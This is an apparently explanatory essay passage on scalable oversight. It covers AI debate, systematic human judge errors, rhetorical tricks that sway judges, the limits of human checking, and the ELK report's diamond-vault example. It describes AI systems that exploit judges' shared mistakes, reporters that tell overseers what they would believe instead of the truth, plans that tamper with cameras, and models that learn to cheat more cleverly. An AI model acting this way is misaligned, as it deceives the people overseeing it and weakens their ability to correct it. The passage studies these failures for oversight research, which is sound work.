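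The experiment also made the judge's task harder than debate requires, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. So even after the critic found a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. In the theoretical versions of debate, the judge only has to check the disputed step. Training could therefore work better with a judge that assesses the reasoning, but the researchers would need a reliable way to grade whole solutions.

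The difference in ability between the judge and the debater was small. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems alone, and the debate-trained model peaked at 74.7%. The two models belong to the same family and probably learned from similar data, so the results may not carry over to people supervising systems far more capable than they are. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may never need to cross a large gap in one step, because each generation of models could judge the next. That makes a small gap more realistic, but mistakes could pass from one generation to the next, and the experiment covered only one generation.

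## When people make the same mistakes on the small questions

Recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and debate all end in leaf questions, which a person, or a model standing in for one, answers directly. Most of the theory described so far assumes those answers are correct, or wrong only by chance. But people also make systematic errors, where most people get the same questions wrong.

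### What a vote can and cannot remove

Suppose each of five people misjudges a leaf question 10% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{5-i}\approx 0.0086$$

If five people each get 10% of the questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 0.9%. If they all get the same 10% wrong, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and so would be a majority of a thousand people who made those same mistakes. Testing each person's accuracy separately would give the same result in both cases.

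Voting can even make answers less accurate. Condorcet's jury theorem is central to arguments that democracies make good decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, but it assumes that voters are independent and each right more than half of the time. If independent voters are each right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, a majority vote among five of them is right 32% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

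Language models on a panel make many of the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models that judged whether answers were correct, the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best jury of three 89.61%. Three judges as accurate as the best one would have reached about 97% if their mistakes had been independent. A jury of models that make different mistakes might do better, but choosing one requires knowing which questions each model gets wrong, which nobody knows once the system is in use.

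*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a similar problem with panels of commercial models. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ verdicts is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when $\rho$ is about 0.44, and at that correlation no number of judges is worth more than 2.3.

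In Carro and colleagues' study, groups of three people gained about as much from voting as independent judges would. But this is an average over many questions, which could include a few that nearly everyone gets wrong.

### Why one misjudged question can be enough

In the earlier debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers, A's total was 10 too high and B traced the error to entry 731, which was 47. Suppose the list is handwritten and everyone misreads that 47 as 57, but reads every other entry correctly. The error rate is only about 0.1%, but A can choose its false half-totals so that the entire excess of 10 falls on that entry. B follows them down to it, as an honest debater should, and the judge looks it up, sees 57 and declares A the winner.

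The same misreading can make an honest A lose. If A gives the correct total, a dishonest B can steer the debate to entry 731, where the judge will think A misreported the number.

A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to who wins. If people misjudge 1% of leaf questions and their errors are independent, an argument with 100 leaf questions has a 63% chance of containing at least one they misjudge. A debater who knows which question it is can steer the debate to it.

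Basic amplification has no opponent searching for small questions that people get wrong in the same way, so it encounters them only as often as they happen to come up. Training on a judge's reward in effect selects for them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that do safety research, arguing that the mistakes left after optimisation are mainly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper's forum version adds that recursive reward modelling and debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

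### Evidence about human judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that nobody knew whether people were good enough judges for debate, and that only experiments on people could show whether they were. They expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it. A biased judge who is willing to adjust could reach unbiased verdicts once a debater points out the bias, but one who accepts anything that confirms a prejudice would reward debaters for appealing to it.

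If this is right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition, and warned that it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also discusses this idea. The results with model judges fit it loosely, since the smallest models sometimes did worse after a debate than alone, but they don't show where the threshold would be for people.

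Irving and Askell proposed starting with experiments in which people play every role. The researchers need to know the true answer, and the debaters need practice, since honest beginners may win only because their opponents haven't learned to lie well. In an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, even a layperson who was present throughout believed the lying debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. For the next trial, the researchers let a judge ask questions during the debate.

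They also hoped to find or train "superjudges", people who are especially good at judging debates. Research on forecasting had identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and had found that a short course in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. But debate is meant for questions without known answers, where nobody can measure a judge's skill directly, and it is unclear whether skill on questions with known answers carries over to them.

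In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods of AI-assisted checking had appeared to succeed. They concluded that the people had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not. People are losing that advantage.

### Rhetoric that moves many judges the same way

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can shift verdicts when the evidence stays the same. Two language models debated a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to repeat an early framing of the case, argue fallaciously, add technical jargon or run longer. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the culprit.

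The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so unscreened tricks might have a smaller effect.

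A shift of this size matters more when developers pool verdicts. In an otherwise evenly balanced case, 58.6% of judges will side with the debater who uses the trick, so a majority of 101 independent judges would side with that debater about 96% of the time. Liu and colleagues refer readers to *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a 2026 preprint by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, for what juries can do and how debaters can exploit them.

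Noticing the manipulation may help people resist it. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Both differences could be due to more careful readers as much as to better habits, but a checklist for judges seems worth testing.

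Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This looks like a strong preference for the first speaker, but the study used only four stories and never swapped the speaking order within a story. Some of the gap may therefore come from how strong the case was in each story. The two figures average about 52%, which is hardly better than guessing.

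Only one side in each debate used a trick, and it was instructed to do so. In training, both debaters could learn such tricks, and their effects might partly cancel out. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these tricks, but not how often trained debaters would find the same weaknesses.

### Letting a debater overrule some answers

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's plan for arguing that a debate-trained system is safe, lists systematic human error among its open problems. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy for cases where nobody knows which questions people get wrong. When researchers do know, they can avoid or rephrase those questions.

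He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$. A tries to establish a claim and B tries to refute it. B may also mark a set of questions and replace people's answers to them with any other answers, provided the set makes up no more than $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$.

If A's case depends on human mistakes, B can mark those questions and correct the answers without needing to convince anyone that people were wrong. An honest A needs an argument that holds whichever answers B changes. In the earlier example, eight of the 12 drug studies were positive. A's claim that most are positive still holds if B may change one answer, but not if B may change two. Like the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, this requirement rules out arguments that fail if any one step is wrong.

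The hard part is choosing $\mu$, which could describe either the questions people ordinarily meet or the leaf questions that trained debaters produce. Debaters might learn to steer towards strange questions that people almost never meet and nearly always misjudge. People could then be right 99.9% of the time on ordinary questions but wrong in most debates.

Researchers can observe the second distribution by watching trained debaters, but they still have to assume that people get most of those questions right. A comment under the post raises the opposite difficulty. If $\mu$ covers every question that people might face, the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of it. B could then overrule all 12 answers about the drug, and A could prove hardly anything.

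B also needs a way to commit to its choices, because a list covering every possible question would be far too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of B, which he calls Cliff, before the debate starts. The researchers ask Cliff about random questions from $\mu$ to check that it doesn't reject too many. Whenever the debate reaches a leaf question, they ask Cliff, reset to its saved state, whether B may change the answer. Cliff would have to work out in advance which answers will matter anywhere in the argument. This could be very hard, and Irving did not know how to spread the work over the debate.

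The researcher Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish $\varepsilon$ when nobody has the true answers. One reply was to compare people's quick answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take longer. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Because the second method sets $\varepsilon$ by what keeps the system useful, the result may be well below people's actual error rate.

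### A winning argument that training does not find

Even with a perfect judge, the debaters have to discover what convinces that judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that earlier theory mostly skips this step. In their model, each round poses a question with two possible answers. A proposer picks an answer and argues for it, and a responder argues against it. The judge then gives a verdict using a fixed rule under which the right answer always has a winning argument. The debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might be using, and they see the verdicts but never the true answers.

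This fails most simply when the responder doesn't try. In one example, the same question comes up in every round and the proposer has two possible arguments. One always leads the judge to the truth, and the other leads to a verdict that depends on the responder's reply. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, a passive responder lets it win, so the proposer never has a reason to change. The proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, and is then wrong in every round.

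Such a responder still counts as optimal under the usual zero-sum score, if optimal means doing as well as possible in the worst case. In that case the proposer always has an unbeatable argument, so every responder does equally badly. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the responder only for rounds it could have won. With that change, the debaters in the example make at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

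In another example, opposed debaters can fail even with the improved score. On one special question, the judge announces the right answer whatever anyone argues. On all the others, the answer is known to be "no", but the proposer has to guess which of two arguments will persuade the judge, and a good responder beats it half of the time. Since the proposer already loses half of its debates in the worst case, guessing at random on the special question doesn't make its worst case any worse. If the special question then comes up in every round, the proposer is wrong in half of them. Debaters that share the goal of finding the truth would remember the first verdict and make at most one mistake.

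The example shows only that opposed debaters may fail to learn, because a proposer that remembered the verdict would meet the same worst-case standard. It also depends on the cooperating debaters aiming for the right answer, which developers cannot count on.

### When some of the verdicts are wrong

Lechner and colleagues also ask what happens if the judge gets up to $k$ rounds wrong. Let $d$ be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters might have to make with a perfect judge. For some sets of possible judges, $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. For any set with a finite $d$, some strategy makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average.

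The proof uses a search through, for example, 40 possible arguments. Exactly one of them convinces the judge if the answer is "yes", and none does if the answer is "no". The debaters can try two arguments per round, so with a perfect judge they know the answer after 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" until then, they make 10 mistakes.

Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first five times it comes up. The debaters have to try every argument six times to be sure, which takes 120 rounds. With the same alternation, this produces 60 mistakes, 50 more than without the five wrong verdicts.

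Ordinary learning, where the learner finds out the true answer after each guess, copes much better. If $L$ is the mistake bound with perfect feedback, $k$ wrong labels raise it to about

$$k+O\!\left(\sqrt{kL}+L\right)$$

Ignoring constant factors, this is roughly 1,100 mistakes for $L=10$ and $k=1{,}000$. With $d=10$ and the same number of wrong verdicts, the debate bound is on the order of 10,000.

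The debate bound is a worst case in which an adversary flips the verdicts that would have revealed the answer. Random errors do less harm. In another of the paper's examples, debaters who argue at random get a correct verdict three quarters of the time from a judge working as intended, and the majority of past verdicts soon gives them the right answer. If the judge also gives a wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, the share of correct verdicts falls to $\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4}=\frac{1}{2}$, and the verdicts carry no information. If these added errors affect less than a third of the rounds, the majority is still right in the long run.

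Systematic human error is closer to the adversarial case. If people consistently reject one unfamiliar but correct argument, all their wrong verdicts occur where the debaters would have learned the most from a correct one. Such error may be even worse than the theorem allows, because the judge in the search eventually accepts the argument, but people with a fixed misconception might never accept it.

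The theorem can't be used to predict how much a judge's mistakes would harm a real training run. Nobody knows how to calculate $d$ for a language model, and such a model has already learned a good deal about what persuades people and what is true before the training starts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the generator's accuracy rose even though the judge made mistakes throughout, but that judge was wrong for many different reasons and could solve two thirds of the problems itself. The theorem does show that we can't assume a judge who gets 1% of debates wrong will produce a model that gets about 1% of answers wrong.

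## Kinds of question that remain beyond human checking

People can check more when they have assistants, a question split into smaller parts, or an opposing debater. But someone still has to judge an explanation by a standard that others share. A good answer needs an explanation the judge can check, and bad answers must not have explanations that look just as good. Each question in the table fails one of these conditions or has no single good answer.

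| Question | Obstacle | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is this long proof of an open conjecture correct? | The few qualified readers don't have time | An explanation exists, but nobody can check it soon enough |
| Does this X-ray from a new clinic show pneumonia? | The answer rests on patterns in a large set of images | There is no explanation to check |
| Would starting school a year later raise people's earnings at 40? | The result comes decades after training | Wrong answers can have equally convincing explanations |
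| Which of two patients should get the last intensive care bed? | People apply different standards | There is no agreed good answer to explain |

Many real questions involve several of these obstacles, and judging research on AI alignment involves all four. Another kind of question concerns facts that people lack the concepts to check. This kind is part of the problem of getting models to report what they know.

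### Proofs that take too long to read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, which can include a main result, its consequences and other proofs of it. One manuscript reportedly proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours.

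Experts often need months or years to check a major result. CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) notes that checking an unreleased OpenAI model's mathematics manuscripts may take far longer than generating them did. OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in February, when it ran a model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

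By the next day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Nobody knows how many errors remain.

About 42% of the main results also have a version in Lean, the formal proof language that Brown-Cohen and colleagues hoped would take over checking exact claims. A program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so fatigue and a confident writing style don't affect the check. Unless the checking program has a fault, a thousand-page proof is as trustworthy as a one-page proof.

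The other 58% still need human readers. If each family has one main result, that leaves about 216 results. If an expert needs two weeks for each, checking them all would take one person more than eight years, while the model produced them in the equivalent of 27 days of ChatGPT Pro's time. Several people can share the work, but few specialists are qualified to judge any one of these proofs.

Even with a formal proof, people must check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 5 − 7 comes out as 0. A proof that $a-b=0$ then shows only that $a$ is no larger than $b$, although a reader might think they are equal. Comparing the formal statement with the intended one usually takes much less work than reading the proof, which makes it a good leaf question, but the reader has to know both Lean and the field.

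People also have to decide whether a result is new. In August, OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the results. OpenAI also said that no one had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who studied the nearly 250-page paper disagreed, saying that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean could not have caught this, because the origin of an idea does not affect whether a proof is valid.

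### Answers learned from data

A model trained on many labelled X-rays may recognise pneumonia without being able to explain how. If it is used at a new clinic, developers can count its mistakes as long as they have reliable diagnoses for that clinic's patients. Checking becomes difficult when they have labels for one group of cases but need answers for a different group.

Debate requires an answer to rest on claims that the debaters can argue about. Prover-estimator debate, for instance, works only if the first debater knows how to answer the claims that support its conclusion, as its co-author Irving has stressed. A model that has only learned to associate certain images with certain labels may not be able to do that.

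Christiano proposed a response in 2020 under the name "learning the prior", and Barnes explained it the following year as imitative generalisation. Instead of training a model to map images straight to diagnoses, developers search for a readable hypothesis $z$ about how the two are related. People judge how plausible $z$ is and use it to predict the known diagnoses. The search looks for

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\left[\log P_H(z)+\sum_i \log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)\right]$$

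Here $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its diagnosis. $P_H(z)$ is how likely people think hypothesis $z$ is before they see the data, and $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is the probability they give to the right diagnosis when they rely on $z$. People then use $z^*$ to answer the new cases, and a model learns to imitate them. Scoring every hypothesis on every image would take people far too long, so other models learn to predict their judgments during the search.

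The aim is to have people decide how to apply what was learned from the old data to new cases. Suppose the hospital that supplied the old data uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, and this scanner prints a small mark on the image. An ordinary model might learn that the mark indicates pneumonia, a rule that would fail at a clinic that uses portable scanners for everyone. A person would find the hypothesis "cloudy patches indicate pneumonia" much more plausible.

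Plausibility alone may not be enough, though. Suppose each hypothesis gives the right diagnosis for 950 of 1,000 images, and people assign 95% probability to whatever diagnosis it predicts. If they consider the cloudy patches 100 times more plausible than the mark, the cloudy-patch hypothesis starts ahead by $\ln 100\approx4.6$ in log-odds. Each extra correct diagnosis adds $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$, so the mark hypothesis would overtake it by predicting two more images correctly.

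A better hypothesis would be that pneumonia causes cloudy patches, and that the mark predicts pneumonia because the first hospital scans its sickest patients in bed. People could then use both the patches and the mark at that hospital, and ignore the mark at the new clinic. The method depends on the search finding such an explanation.

It also depends on $z$ being short enough to read. If a good diagnosis draws on 10,000 small cues, nobody can judge the whole list or keep it in mind while looking at an image. A false entry about a rare disease could easily go unnoticed, and it would not lower the score for fitting the data if none of the training images shows that disease.

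Christiano proposes storing a large $z$ inside a model that people can question, and using amplification or debate to check its replies. This makes larger hypotheses usable, but it brings back the problems of amplification and debate. A false entry may be hard to find, and people may misjudge the cues in the same way. The search also rewards whatever people find plausible, so it can exploit their mistakes.

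### Results that arrive after training

A model that advises on raising the school starting age might cite countries where earnings went up after they raised it decades ago. An opponent can reply that those economies were growing anyway. Debate can bring out both points and expose a made-up statistic, but the judge still has to decide how much each point matters, and won't learn for 35 years whether that decision was right.

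Developers could train on an earlier measure, such as test scores at age seven. But a child who started school later is older than their classmates and may score higher for that reason alone. A model rewarded for test scores would then recommend a later start even if starting later did nothing for earnings.

Developers could also use old decisions whose results are known. Those results may be in the model's training data, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can judge a new proposal. Short-term forecasts avoid this problem because developers can wait for the outcome. A standard test needs about 200 settled yes-or-no forecasts to tell a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. However, a model that predicts next month's unemployment figures well might still be poor at predicting the effects of a school reform over several decades.

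People could check some answers quickly by trying them out, but doing so would be dangerous. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike considers code from an AI system that might contain a deliberate attack. Running the code would be the easiest test, but reviewers have to be sure it is safe first. He says rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Rice's theorem, which he cites, rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's code what it will do. Reviewers can still require code simple enough for them to check, but they would have to reject safe programs that are too complicated.

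### Disagreement about what makes an answer good

Two doctors can agree on every fact about two patients and still disagree about who should get the last bed. One would treat the patient with more years left to live, and the other would treat the patient in more immediate danger. Neither is making a systematic error like those in the previous section, so asking better-informed judges may not resolve the disagreement.

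Ordinary reward modelling can hide such a dispute because it gives each answer a single score. If 60% of raters hold a moral view, strong training could make the model express that view almost every time, as in the earlier example of a user's false belief.

With three options, there may be no ranking that matches the majority. Suppose a hospital considers giving the bed to the youngest patient, the sickest patient or the one who has waited longest. The raters fall into three equal groups:

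| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Youngest | Sickest | Longest wait |
| 2 | Sickest | Longest wait | Youngest |
| 3 | Longest wait | Youngest | Sickest |

Majority preferences can form a circle. Two thirds of raters might prefer the youngest patient to the sickest, two thirds the sickest to the one who has waited longest, and two thirds the one who has waited longest to the youngest. A reward model gives each option a single score, so it cannot score each one above the next all the way round. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts that raters are evenly split on every pair. In a real sample, small chance differences in who rated which pair would determine what the model learns to recommend.

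Debate doesn't remove the disagreement either. In Go, the debaters and the judge agree on how to count the score, so the debaters only have to find good moves. In the hospital bed case, people disagree about the scoring rule itself, and a debater trained on one group of judges will learn to appeal to that group's values. Amplification has the same difficulty when $H$ combines the answers, because another person could reasonably weigh the costs and benefits of a transit design differently.

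People can still check part of the answer by judging the explanation against a standard, such as which patient would gain more years of life or what a hospital's written policy implies. But someone has to choose the standard, and for a public hospital that is partly a question of who has the authority to choose.

### Whether research is easier to judge than to produce

People cannot directly check whether a new training method will keep a model honest once the model is more capable than its supervisors. The supporting work might run to hundreds of pages, and experienced researchers may trust or doubt it without being able to say exactly why. No one can test the method decisively until someone builds the more capable model, and researchers disagree about what would count as success.

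This question matters a great deal for the three methods because many of their supporters want to use them to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Leike plans to build a system that is useful for this work without having to solve alignment for every possible system. People would check its research and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate.

Leike argues that judging is easier than producing in many areas. Spectators can follow a football match without being able to play at that level, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and companies spend much less time assessing their employees than the employees spend working. In most of these cases, though, the judge can see results, such as the score of the match or how the phone works in use. Leike gives dietary supplements as a counterexample, since buyers can't tell what a pill contains without laboratory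 equipment, and many of the products are poor.

Peer review is a closer comparison because reviewers usually have to judge a paper before anyone has built on it. Leike adds that the two NeurIPS committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highest. Their overall agreement was 77%, but if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, each would still reject about 46% of the papers that the other accepts. Reviewers seem good at recognising the papers that stand out most, but fairly unreliable about the rest.

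Leike also points out that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone. This is a fair point against relying on human researchers alone, but it doesn't make the work easier to judge. He says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

### What strong search does to a reviewer

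Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the deeper objection that people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones developed against arguments made by other people. An AI system that searches much harder than a person for highly rated arguments will eventually find some that people rate highly for the wrong reasons, but it has to search harder if its arguments are to be more useful than a person's. He compares the reviewer to a computer that works reliably for years until an attacker finds an input nobody had thought of.

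Yudkowsky explains this with a simple statistical model. Let $V$ be the true value of a proposal and $D$ the reviewer's error, so that the rating is $U=V+D$. If $V$ and $D$ are independent and follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the average value of a proposal with rating $u$ is

$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_D^2}\,u$$

If the proposals' true values and the rating errors have equal variances, a proposal rated 3 is worth 1.5 on average. The rating overstates its value, but higher-rated proposals are still better on average. Ratings become a less reliable way to choose when reviewers judge some kinds of proposal much less accurately than others.

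Suppose $V$ has a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of proposals and 10 for the other 1%.

| Rating | Share that are of the badly judged kind | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.48 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |

Someone who insists on proposals rated 6 ends up with worse research than someone who accepts a 3, even though the reviewer is the same and nobody has tried to deceive them. Leike's rule of discarding whatever people can't evaluate would solve this problem only if reviewers can tell the 1% apart from the other proposals.

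The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises the similar concern that optimisation will leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano describes something similar in current training, where he argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This shows that correcting the errors people notice can leave the others in place, though not how often that would happen with research papers.

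Yudkowsky's argument about what happens under a strong enough search is convincing, and Leike accepts that nobody can optimise a measure of research quality indefinitely. They differ on whether AI systems can produce enough useful alignment research before the reviewers' judgment becomes unreliable. The statistical model can't settle this, because nobody has measured how much less accurately people judge some kinds of research than others, or how common those kinds are.

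Supporters of debate hope it will let people check harder questions. People can judge a single step of a mathematical proof without reading the rest, and the steps don't have to become more complicated as the theorems get harder. If researchers could split other arguments in the same way, a persuasive writer would find it much harder to mislead the judge. The physics debates of 2020 showed that splitting arguments this way is difficult.

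Yudkowsky and Irving discussed this dispute in August 2026 at the ILIAD III conference, in a conversation that gustaf (2026) wrote up in *Transcript*. Irving was then chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is broader than the one about persuasive arguments, since institutions could fail even if a careful reviewer could tell good research from bad.

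Christiano's view in November 2026 lies between these positions. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better ways of grading AI outputs to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find the solution. People, or AI systems they trust, would then have to judge whether the proposed solution works.

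### Evidence that could separate the positions

High agreement among reviewers would not settle the dispute, because Leike would expect them to agree about good research, and Yudkowsky would also expect them to agree about an argument that exploits a weakness they all share.

A better test would vary how strongly papers are optimised for reviewers' approval. Researchers could plant serious flaws in alignment papers, have a model write many versions of each paper, and pick the version with the highest score from a reward model trained on reviewers' ratings. Reviewers with AI assistance would then look for the flaws. If they found about as many when each paper was picked from 10,000 versions as when it was picked from ten, Leike's case would be much stronger. If ratings rose while reviewers found fewer flaws, that would support Yudkowsky. Leike already recommends planting flaws to measure how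 much AI assistance helps, but researchers can only plant kinds of flaws they know about.

The test also has to be large enough. Irving says that experiments on oversight since the 2020 work have been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more studies with human participants and new question sets designed to provoke such arguments. Reliably detecting even a fall in judges' accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 290 independent verdicts in each group. The consultancy group in Carro and colleagues' study had 80 people.

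OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs of the results in its manuscripts, so mathematicians could also record their verdicts on the unformalised results now and check them against Lean later. A failed attempt at formalisation wouldn't prove that a result is wrong, so researchers would need to find a specific error before counting an argument as faulty. The comparison would measure how often experts accept faulty arguments from a model that is very good at writing plausible mathematics. If they often did, the outlook for alignment research would be poor, because mathematicians agree far more closely than alignment researchers on what counts as a valid argument. A low error rate would support Leike's view, but only for research whose arguments people can spell out as fully as a proof.

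## What a trained model does on questions nobody can check

Training can reward only answers that somebody has judged. On all other questions, a model's behaviour depends on how it generalises. It may keep answering honestly, or it may give whatever answer people would approve. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which researchers usually call the ELK report.

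### Two reporters that pass the same training

Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault by controlling machinery too complicated for people to operate. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos to train a reward model, and the system looks for actions whose predicted video gets a high score from that model.

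Some actions would produce a good video even though the diamond is gone. The system might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the swap into account, so it has information about the swap that the people watching lack. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts when nobody can check the report.

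Developers could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator puts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point where the diamond is.
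- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| Later: a perfect fake replaces it | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

Both earn the full reward in training, and it isn't obvious which one would result from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters. If people mislabel some cases in a predictable way, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes. A system that used the human simulator to judge plans would again favour plans that fool people.

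Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they find one coherent way it could fail. They show that honest generalisation is not guaranteed, but they don't estimate how often it would fail.

### What better-informed people would change

One way to tell the reporters apart is to label cases that would fool an onlooker. A person could run the vault, exploit a software flaw others are unlikely to think of, and record what really happened. A reporter that imitates the onlooker gets these cases wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks every flaw a human could think of, gets them right. This second reporter still misses an attack using a physical effect in the electronics that nobody understands.

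The next step is to help people understand more, and Christiano and colleagues consider using debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling to do this. They assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, so that AI assistants do research, describe the results honestly and teach them to the person who labels the cases. The labels then cover many attacks that people could not have understood alone.

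The ELK report's counterexample is that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. Gradient descent changes the predictor in whatever way improves the predictions, while people learn through arguments and experiments that they can follow. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more compute to train.

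The report's goal is a solution that needs only slightly more computing power than training the system without safeguards. Within that limit, the assistants may be unable to explain everything the predictor has learned. If so, a reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible within the limit would pass every check but miss an attack that depends on the unexplained part.

A supporter of debate could reply that an opponent with the same knowledge would point out the attack. This helps only if the opponent can back up its claim in steps that the judge can check. Who is right therefore depends on how much work it takes to turn what a model has learned into checkable explanations, which nobody has measured. If it takes little work, the three methods could cover most of what the predictor knows. If it takes a lot, they still let people check more questions, but the two reporters can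 differ on the rest.

Imitative generalisation, described in the previous section, might close this gap by searching directly for the hypothesis that helps people predict best. But the best hypothesis may contain nothing that matches a familiar idea like "diamond". People could then use it to predict the video but not to find out whether the diamond is safe. The ELK report calls this ontology mismatch.

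Developers could also leave the labels unchanged and try to make training prefer the direct translator. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK report, offered prizes for ideas of this kind. It received 197 proposals and made 56 awards worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a full prize, a proposal had to get past the counterexamples already published, but the center found a new counterexample to each main type of proposal.

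One idea was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, putting it up a little faster on each attempt. The human simulator reports a theft every time until the screen goes up between two camera frames, and then reports that all is well. The direct translator's answer hardly changes. However, a slight change is hard to define. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change to its internal state but a large one in the world.

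### Conditions for honest answers

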